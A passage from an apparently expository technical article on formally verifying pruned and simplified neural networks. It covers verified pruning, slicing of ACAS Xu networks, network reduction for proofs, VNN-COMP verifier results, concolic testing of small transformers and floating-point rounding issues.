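A single input, even a very rare one, can refute equivalence. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes a weaker guarantee, that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a given share of the input region. This distinguishes a pruned network that differs from the original by more than ε on 0.5% of inputs from one that does so on 10%. In the two-neuron example, the outputs differ by at most 0.1 on 52.5% of the rectangle, so the networks would pass if the required share were 50% and fail if it were 60%.

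This share is difficult to calculate directly for larger networks, so Li and colleagues bound it using a probability inequality that accounts for the variance of the difference. In one example with a single input, their method guarantees that the difference is small enough for at least 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method. Both figures are very conservative, since directly checking the linear bounds in the same example guarantees 77.8%.

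A share of a region, or a probability under a uniform distribution, is a poor measure of safety if the real inputs cluster where the networks disagree.

### What if the original network is wrong?

An equivalent network preserves the original's errors. If the original confidently labels a blurred 7 as a 1, a δ-Top-1 equivalent network has to do the same. If the original exceeds a safety limit by more than ε at some input, every ε-equivalent network exceeds it there too. This can happen in practice, since some of the ACAS Xu networks violate their safety properties. If finetuning corrects an error, the verifier reports the correction as a counterexample, and someone has to work out which network is right.

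Teuber and colleagues reply that the original is a component the engineer already trusts. An equivalence proof is meant to show that pruning has not introduced new behaviour, and the quality of the old behaviour is checked separately on the original. This can save work, because an engineer can verify the original thoroughly once and transfer the result to every pruned version whose ε is within the margin.

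The reply is only as strong as those checks, and a confidence threshold adds another assumption. A pruned network that meets the guarantee will repeat any errors the original makes confidently, and if the original is rarely confident, most inputs have no guarantee. Calibration, which adjusts a network so that its confidence matches how often it is right, can reduce both problems, but it must be done before the original is used as the specification.

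## Removing only what a proof allows: verified pruning and network reduction

The methods in the earlier sections check a network after pruning. If the check fails, the engineer has to restore some weights and try again. In verified pruning, the engineer deletes a neuron only after a verifier has proved that removing it can't change the outputs, or can change them only within a tolerance.

### Deleting an always-off neuron and merging an always-on one

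Take a network with three hidden neurons, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1 as before:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.2·x₂ + 0.5) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 2)

The third neuron's sum lies between −4 and −1, so the neuron is always off and we can delete it together with its output weight of 3. The second neuron's sum lies between 0.3 and 1.7. This neuron is always on, so its ReLU has no effect and we can merge its formula into the output:

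y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − 0.2·x₂ − 0.5

One neuron is left, and the output is unchanged for every input in the rectangle. Magnitude pruning would have removed the second neuron first, because it has the smallest incoming weights, and this would have changed the output by up to 1.7.

In larger networks, merging an always-on neuron can add more weights than it removes. If the neuron has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights, merging it removes 100 weights but can require up to 2,500 new connections that skip its layer. Several merged neurons in the same layer can share these connections, and if the whole layer is always on, it and the next layer combine into a single affine map. Removing always-off neurons requires no new connections. The number of removed neurons can therefore overstate how much smaller the network became if many of them were always on.

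### Neurons that are removable without being stable

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, built on an earlier method by Gokulanathan and colleagues that removed only always-off neurons. They look for four kinds of removable neuron:

| Kind | Condition | Effect on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| phase-redundant | the neuron is always off or always on | none |
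| forward-redundant | the neuron is unstable, but later layers cancel the effect of removing it | none |
| result-preserving | removal may change the scores but never the winning class | same label |
| relaxed-redundant | a straight line can replace the neuron's ReLU within a set tolerance | bounded change |

For a relaxed-redundant neuron whose sum a lies between l and u, the best line is

h = u·a/(u − l) − l·u/(2(u − l))

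and its largest error is −l·u/(2(u − l)). The error is small if l or u is close to zero, which means that the neuron is almost stable.

This is enough to prune the original two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.2·x₂), safely. Neuron 2's sum ranges from −0.2 to 1.2, so a line can replace its ReLU with an error of at most 0.086. The network becomes approximately

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.857·x₁ − 0.171·x₂ − 0.086

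The original network met its limits of −0.9 and 0.9 with a margin of 0.1, so the new one meets them too. Its outputs range from about −0.77 to 0.89. Deleting neuron 2 without replacing it broke the specification, as did deleting only its weight of 0.2.

### Bounds first, expensive queries last

Lahav and Katz arrange the checks so that the fast ones settle most neurons:

1. An integer programming solver computes bounds on each neuron's sum, with a limit of 10 seconds per query. If time runs out, the solver still returns valid bounds, though looser ones. Neurons that these bounds prove stable go immediately.
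2. The tool runs the network on many random inputs. A neuron that is on for one input and off for another can't be stable, so the tool drops it from the stability check.
3. The verifier Marabou checks the remaining candidates, with a limit of four hours per query. To test whether an unstable neuron is removable, it compares two copies of the network, one with the neuron's ReLU and one without, and searches for an input on which they disagree.
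4. If the user permits some error, the tool replaces further ReLUs with lines, starting with the smallest errors, until the bound on the total error reaches the limit.

Neurons that can each be removed alone may not be removable together. Suppose a class leads by 0.3 and each of two neurons contributes 0.2 to that lead. Removing either one leaves the class ahead, but removing both puts it behind. Lahav and Katz therefore run a final query on the whole set of result-preserving neurons they want to remove.

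Lahav and Katz tested the approach on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Over the full input domain, 4% of the neurons were always off, and including those that were always on raised the share to 4.2%, or about 13 neurons per network. A tolerance of 0.001 per neuron raised it to 4.6%, with a bound of 2.64 on the output error. With a tolerance of 0.01, the share reached 4.9% but the error bound rose to 525.1, because errors add up within a layer and large weights amplify them in the next. They say these bounds are far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller.

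### A small network for each slice of the input region

More neurons become stable if the input region is smaller. In the original two-neuron network, neither neuron is stable over the whole rectangle. Halving both input ranges gives four boxes. In the two boxes where x₂ is positive, both neurons are always on and the network reduces to 0.8·x₂. In the box where x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is negative, neuron 2 is always on. Only the fourth box still needs both ReLUs.

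Lahav and Katz use a method they call slicing. They halved each of the five ACAS Xu input ranges three times, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 slices, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each one. At run time, a program looks up the slice that contains the input and evaluates only that slice's network.

They ran the complete procedure on 50 randomly chosen slices:

| Step | Neurons removed, as a share of all neurons |
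|---|---|
| stable according to the computed bounds | 68.5% |
| stable according to Marabou | 1.7% |
| result-preserving | 12.3% |
| total | 82.5% |

The bounds step alone, run on all 32,768 slices, removed 67.3% of the neurons, so the sample seems typical in this respect. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, reporting a reduction of up to 71% in overall network size. Results varied greatly between slices. In some, every neuron was removed, leaving a single affine map, while in another only 58% could be removed. The final query on the combined set succeeded in 75% of the slices. Removing result-preserving neurons changes the scores, so the guarantee for those neurons covers only the recommended manoeuvre.

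Lahav and Katz report time limits but no total running time. The bounds step makes two queries for each of 300 neurons, which takes up to 100 minutes per slice, or about six years for all the slices on one processor. The actual time was presumably far shorter, since many queries finish early. Marabou's four-hour queries are a bigger obstacle than the bounds step to running the complete procedure on every slice.

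Slicing also uses far more memory than the original ACAS Xu networks, which take up 3 MB. Even if every slice shrank to an affine map with 30 numbers, the 45 networks would need about 44 million numbers, or 177 MB at four bytes each. Slicing thus gives up some of the memory saved by replacing the 2 GB lookup table with networks, to make evaluation faster.

Images require too many slices, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ slices. In *Network Simplification*, a slide presentation of the same work, Lahav and Katz don't expect slicing to work well on image recognition. They suggest slicing at a small layer in the middle of the network instead, but have not tested this.

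### Training a network to have removable neurons

Image classifiers can have many stable neurons without any slicing if training encourages them. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with a penalty on the total size of the weights, small enough not to reduce accuracy. They then removed or merged stable neurons, which eliminated about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections on MNIST, and up to 56% of the connections on CIFAR-10. The compressed networks give the same outputs as the originals for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and need no retraining.

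Earlier methods solved separate optimisation problems for each neuron. Serra and colleagues instead search for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state that no previous input has produced. Each such input rules out some candidates for stability. When the solver proves that no more such inputs exist, the remaining candidates must be stable. Running the training images through the network beforehand rules out many candidates in seconds. On CIFAR-10, the method was a median of 183 times faster than the previous one, and it could process networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800 within minutes.

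Liu (2023), in *Research on Enhancing the Reliability of Neural Network-Based Systems using Testing*, removes neurons that stay inactive in testing, even after a directed search for inputs that would activate them. This avoids Marabou's timeouts, and on ACAS Xu it removed nearly the same neurons as Lahav and Katz's method. Tests can show that a neuron is unstable but can't prove that it is stable, so an untested input may still activate a deleted neuron. Liu therefore verifies the smaller network and finetunes it on any counterexamples.

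### Merging proportional neurons

An unstable neuron can also be redundant if its output is always a fixed multiple of another neuron's. For example, let A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and B = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2), so that B is always 2A. If a neuron in the next layer computes 3A − B, we can delete B and change A's weight from 3 to 1.

*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) uses lumpability, a technique for shrinking Markov chains (models of systems that move randomly between states) by combining equivalent states, to derive a rule for merging neurons. Two neurons in the same layer can merge if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. This works because ReLU(r·a) = r·ReLU(a) for any positive r. The rule holds for all inputs, so the method needs neither an input region nor a verifier.

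In deeper layers, the comparison must use the weights left by earlier merges. The condition printed in the paper instead adds up the original weights from each merged group without adjusting for scale, which can give the wrong result. Suppose neuron C takes input only from A and neuron D only from B, both with weight 1 and the same nonzero bias. Under the printed condition, C and D count as equivalent, even though B's output is twice A's. In the merged network, their weights from A are 1 and 2, so they are not equivalent.

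Trained neurons are unlikely to be exactly proportional, so Ressi and colleagues also tried two looser conditions. The first lets a neuron's weights be a combination of several other neurons' weights. This is exact only where the other neurons' sums have the same sign. If the sums are 1 and −1, ReLU of the total is 0, but the two ReLU outputs add to 1. The second condition allows small deviations from an exact combination.

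To measure the loss in accuracy, they took a layer of 128 neurons in an MNIST classifier and overwrote most of the neurons with combinations of the rest. After retraining the other layers, they merged the overwritten neurons. If all the weights in the layer were positive, merging exact combinations didn't reduce accuracy. Deviations of up to 15% of the average weight reduced it only moderately, especially when each combination involved many neurons. With weights of both signs, as in ordinary networks, accuracy fell quickly. Because the layers were artificial, these tests don't show how many neurons an ordinary network could lose. There is also no bound on how much the outputs can change under the looser conditions. A verifier could restore the guarantee for exact combinations by proving that the sums never have opposite signs in the input region.

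### Reducing a network only for the proof

Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, shrink a network only to make verification faster. The engineer still deploys the original network.

The method computes the range of each neuron's output over the input region and groups neurons whose ranges lie close together. It deletes the grouped neurons and adds to the next layer's biases the full range of what those neurons could have contributed, so the biases become intervals instead of single numbers.

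In the original two-neuron network, suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. Neuron 1 then outputs between 0.6 and 0.8, and neuron 2 between 0.52 and 0.64. If we delete both neurons and replace them with these ranges, the output lies between 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04 and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28. This range contains the exact one, 0.08 to 0.16, and proves that the output stays within the limits of −0.9 and 0.9. If the upper limit were 0.2, the result would be inconclusive. Over the whole rectangle, the same step gives −1.2 to 2, which is no better than plain intervals.

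Ladner and Althoff prove that the reduced network's output set always contains the original's, so any property proved for the reduced network also holds for the original. A violation found on the reduced network may not occur in the original. Their tool starts with very few neurons and restores more if the proof fails, until it reaches the full network.

On MNIST classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average, and the tool still verified every image tested at ε = 0.01. In the ReLU networks examined most closely, most of the merged neurons were always off for the region, which is the same effect that makes slicing work. The method also groups pixels, since neighbouring ones often have similar values. For one convolutional network, this reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average and the time per image from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. On ACAS Xu, 61% of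 the neurons remained, and the time for one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. There the tool reduced the network once and reused the smaller version for every smaller box during branch and bound, which is sound because a neuron's range over a region also holds for any part of it.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a simpler preprocessing step that removes only stable ReLU neurons and then rewrites the network as an ordinary sequence of affine and ReLU layers, which most verifiers accept.

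A network reduced by Ladner and Althoff's method would be useless in a vehicle. In the example, it outputs an interval, and using the midpoint as the output would give 0.12 for every input. Outside the region, even the interval may be wrong. The method can still help verify a network pruned for deployment. The engineer treats the pruned network as the original and reduces a temporary copy to speed up the proof.

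### How much a proof allows, compared with magnitude pruning

Ordinary pruning removes far more than most of these methods do. For example, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), a study of how networks divide into groups of neurons, pruned networks with four layers of 256 neurons to 90% sparsity as a routine part of training.

| Method | Removed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| magnitude pruning | often 90% of weights | none |
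| Lahav and Katz, no slicing or tolerance | 4.2% of neurons (ACAS Xu) | same outputs over the full input domain |
| Lahav and Katz, with slicing | 82.5% of neurons per slice (ACAS Xu) | same advice within each slice |
| Serra and colleagues | about 20% of neurons, 40% of connections (MNIST) | same outputs for every valid image |
| Ressi and colleagues, exact rule | only proportional neurons | same outputs for every input |
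| Ladner and Althoff | 85–95% of neurons (MNIST) | proofs transfer to the original within one region |

The largest reductions with a guarantee apply to one small region of inputs at a time. A neuron that does nothing for slight variations of one image may be essential for another, so an engineer can't delete it from a classifier that has to recognise both.

Finetuning the smaller network breaks its guarantee, since the proof depends on the exact weights. In the three-neuron example, the merged formula reproduces the old outputs only if its coefficients stay at −1, −0.2 and −0.5. Exact removal doesn't reduce accuracy, so finetuning has no lost accuracy to recover. An engineer who needs a much smaller network can use magnitude pruning and finetuning first, then remove the remaining stable neurons. The guarantee then covers only the removal of those neurons, so the finetuned network still needs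 its own check against the specification.

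## How large a network symbolic methods can handle

Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), yet they fail on many problems involving networks with only 70,000, so there is no single size limit. The computation required depends on the number of paths, the size of the linear problem on each path, the number of inputs and the width of the input region.

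### Four sources of cost

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ paths. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ paths. A computer that had checked a billion paths a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Deleting half the neurons would reduce the limit to its square root, about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, which is still far too many to check. Listing paths works only because most are infeasible, and even then the Dortmund search took 15 hours for 38 ReLUs.

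The linear problem on each path grows too. A path condition has one inequality per ReLU, and each inequality can have one coefficient per input, so an ACAS Xu path has up to 300 × 5 = 1,500 coefficients. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe photo classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and 3,072 inputs, where the same calculation gives 5.4 million. Weight pruning does not necessarily shrink these inequalities in proportion to the weights it removes, because a third-layer neuron with only three incoming weights left can still depend on every pixel through the three neurons that feed it.

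The number of inputs limits how many paths can be feasible, which is partly why exact enumeration often works on the five-input ACAS Xu networks. With 50 or more inputs, a first layer of 50 neurons can produce all 2⁵⁰ combinations of states. Narrowing the input region also leaves fewer feasible paths because more neurons are stable there, and slicing exploits this effect.

### Finding a counterexample is NP-complete

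"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. Problems in NP have short proofs for "yes" answers, while those in coNP have short proofs for "no" answers. Here the proof can be a path, written as one on/off state per ReLU, because a linear program can quickly find a violating input on a given path. The problem is NP-complete because every other problem in NP also translates into it.

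The translation is easy to see for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 when the clause fails, which happens only for b = 1 and a = c = 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. With one such neuron per clause, the whole list is satisfiable if some input of zeros and ones makes every neuron output 0. The network also accepts values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to exclude them. For each variable, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum of these terms to be zero leaves only the inputs that count.

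Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark of this type, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Its networks use one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so they can have up to 700 ReLUs and therefore 2⁷⁰⁰ paths. Three of the seven ranked tools still solved all 100 problems, half of which have no counterexample.

NP-completeness, like the hardness result for equivalence, describes only the worst case, so there is no contradiction. Sparsity doesn't rule out that worst case. With 100 variables, each clause neuron in the construction above uses only 3 of 100 possible incoming weights, so the hard networks are already about 97% sparse.

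### What verifiers solve in competition

Since theory says so little about individual networks, the best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, one of which withdrew, and the organisers used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on seven of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
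|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photos, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | at most 11 min on average | 32 of 32 |
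| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The averages in the last two rows follow from a six-hour cap on each benchmark's total time. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, so a high share doesn't mean the networks were safe. α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 problems on the seven-layer classifiers mentioned above and their digit versions, but 131 of those were counterexamples.

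In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the competition grew to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. On CIFAR-100, the share it solved rose from 64.5% to 80% with the same time limit, although the two rounds may have used different images. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months by having AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from it on the regular benchmarks.

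One new benchmark tests the limits more directly, using six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%). The benchmark's 60 problems range in difficulty from easy ones to 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

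### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 problems but only 62.5% of the vision transformer problems, even though VGG16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters. The comparison is uneven because some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one shade. α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, also removed problems that could be proved with simple bounds, so the percentages solved on those benchmarks are for hard cases rather than typical ones.

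The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. In 2025, five of the seven tools solved every problem. nnenum, which builds on path enumeration, found all 17 counterexamples but completed only one of the 15 proofs. Having few inputs helps, but it doesn't make enumeration practical for every large network.

ReluSplitter, a program that generates hard benchmarks, separates size from difficulty in another way. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but more neurons are unstable. Suppose a neuron's sum a always lies between 0.3 and 2, so that the neuron simply outputs a. The formula

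1 + ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(1 − a)

gives the same value, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. On a 2025 benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks with at most 625,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems and the next best tool 35%. These shares cover both kinds of network, so they don't measure the effect of the rewriting alone.

Training also affects how often verification times out. In tests by Ladner and colleagues on provably robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% when the permitted pixel change was 2/255. At 8/255, verification timed out on only 1.3% of images at both widths, even though a larger region normally makes verification harder. The 8/255 networks were trained separately for the larger change and probably had fewer unstable neurons. They were also much less accurate, at about 57% compared with 84%.

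### Why transformers don't split into linear pieces

Once we fix the state of every neuron in a ReLU network, an affine map remains. This is not true of a transformer, which represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as word fragments or patches of an image. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value, and combines them as follows:

S = Q·Kᵀ/√d
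output = softmax(S)·V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The scores S determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Since Q and K both depend on the input, the scores contain products of inputs.

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two tokens, the first of which is an unknown number v. The first token's attention score for itself is 3(v + 1)²/√2, a parabola that no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce exactly. Softmax then adds exponentials and a division, and multiplying by the value matrix V adds another product.

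Verifiers can still enclose these functions between linear bounds. However, splitting an unstable ReLU removes its approximation error, whereas halving the range of a parabola only reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size. A proof may therefore need many more splits if the margin is small.

### Concolic testing of small transformers

Hong and colleagues search for failures with PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python. Like DeepCheck, PyCT runs the network on an actual image and records the branch conditions. It then reverses one of them and uses a solver to find an input that takes the other branch. The group had to rewrite the attention layers in plain Python so that PyCT could trace them. Because the solver's formulas can't include exponentials of unknown values, PyCT replaces the arguments with concrete numbers from the current run. This makes the formulas approximate, so PyCT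 counts a success only after running the new input through the original model.

Most of the branches in the attention layers come from the softmax code, which compares the scores in each row to find the largest and subtracts it from all of them to avoid overflow. In the two-token example, v starts at 2 and the second token's highest score is for the first token. Reversing that comparison requires 12 > 6v + 6, or v < 1. The solver returns v = −3, which changes the predicted class from 9 to 8.

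Subtracting the largest score doesn't change the result of softmax, so crossing a branch that determines which score is largest doesn't switch the network to a new formula the way crossing a ReLU branch does. But a token then attends most to a different token, so the branch is a reasonable place to look for a changed label.

One run produces many branches, so PyCT first tries those linked to the most influential neurons. It estimates influence with SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the values that led to it. It also penalises branches with long path conditions.

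The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images per network. PyCT could change one of an image's 3,072 input values and had 900 seconds to alter the label. Hong and colleagues compared it with differential evolution, which improves a population of random changes by looking only at the model's outputs:

| Network | Parameters | Labels changed by PyCT | Labels changed by differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
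| transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 |
| transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 |
| transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 (a smaller version) | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 |

PyCT had the most success on the two largest networks. A search can succeed on a network with many weaknesses even if the network would be hard to verify. The influence ranking mainly saved time. In a separate test on the two-layer transformer, it raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds, excluding the time to compute the ranking.

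These results contain no proofs. PyCT found no change for 46 of the 100 images on the two-layer transformer, but a change could still exist on a path it didn't reach. For ordinary 8-bit images, brute force could determine whether one exists. Each of the 3,072 values has 255 alternatives, which gives 783,360 changed images, and a graphics processor could probably classify them all within the same 15 minutes. A solver is more useful when several values can change together, because there are then far too many combinations to try. Hong and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

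### The distance to language models

The largest of these transformers has about 400,000 parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions, and some have more than a trillion. Removing half the weights of a trillion-parameter model would leave 500 billion, still more than a million times as many as the two-layer transformer has.

Pruning could reduce the memory and arithmetic each run needs if the hardware can skip the zeros. It would not remove the products and exponentials in the attention layers or shorten the prompt. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so deleting one of their neurons doesn't remove an on/off branch.

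The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid the problem because only the small network that reads a language model's output has to be verified. The language model represents each sentence as 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The input region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these verification problems safe and found counterexamples for the other 647. Each proof covers the small network within its box, but not the language model or any new rewording that falls outside the box.

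Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper on verifying large GPT models, the family of transformers behind ChatGPT.

### Proofs over real numbers and code that rounds

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

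In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another, and they published two sets of scores, one with a small tolerance and one without. The 2026 rules make verdicts repeatable by fixing the software environment, but Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference run in that environment also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

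As in the earlier margin argument, a proof also covers the running code if its margin is larger than any change rounding can cause. For the original two-neuron network, the margin of 0.1 is large enough, because 32-bit rounding would change the output by less than a millionth. For a deep network, the limit on the rounding error needs a separate proof.

Quantising the weights can cause much larger changes. Suppose a chip stores every weight as a multiple of 0.5. The weight 0.2 in the two-neuron network then rounds to zero, which has the same effect as pruning it, and the output can reach 1. With multiples of 0.25, the weight becomes 0.25 and the output stays between −0.75 and 0.75. An engineer who prunes and then quantises a network should therefore verify it using the weights the chip stores.

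The competition includes an extreme case of quantisation, traffic-sign classifiers in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems and proved none safe. Only the other two could have been safe, so the lack of proofs is mostly due to the networks rather than the verifier.

An engineer can also verify the code itself. One approach describes every addition and multiplication bit by bit, including its rounding, but this gives the solver a much harder problem than a list of linear inequalities. If there are few inputs and each has few possible values, the engineer can instead run the deployed program on every combination. For example, if each of the five ACAS Xu inputs had 256 possible values, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations per run, a processor that performs 10 trillion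 operations a second would need about 50 minutes. The result would account for rounding, quantisation and programming errors, as long as the test ran the same code on the same type of chip. Images have too many combinations to test this way. Even if each of 784 pixels can only stay the same or move one shade up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

The verifier's code can also be wrong. The 2025 benchmark SoundnessBench consists of 50 problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the problems as safe and CORA reported 18.

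### What verifiers give up to reach larger networks

The most common way to handle a larger network is to shrink the input region. One competition benchmark uses image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and in 2025 three tools solved at least 99 of its 100 problems. Its input regions cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further, so each proof covers only a tiny part of the images it will capture.

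A verifier can also accept loose bounds and never split. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds once. In 2026, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Such a quick check can expose most of the failures in a newly pruned network, but proving the remaining cases safe usually takes a full search.

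Partial exploration, as in PyCT, provides no proofs, but statistical methods still provide a weaker guarantee. For large networks, the verifier NNV can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on samples and derives an output range that should contain the output for a new sample with a chosen probability, such as 99%. This scales well because it only requires running the network, but it can miss rare failures, and the probability holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

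The 2025 results on CIFAR-100 should be treated with caution. NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. The organisers penalised 19 of NNV's answers when they allowed a small tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether conformal prediction produced those answers.

SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a problem as safe if those outputs stay within the limits. It gives neither a proof nor a stated probability that the answer is right. It reported 816 of the sentence-classifier problems as safe, and 403 of those answers were wrong under the scoring with a tolerance. These networks have only 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all the same problems within the 20-second limit.
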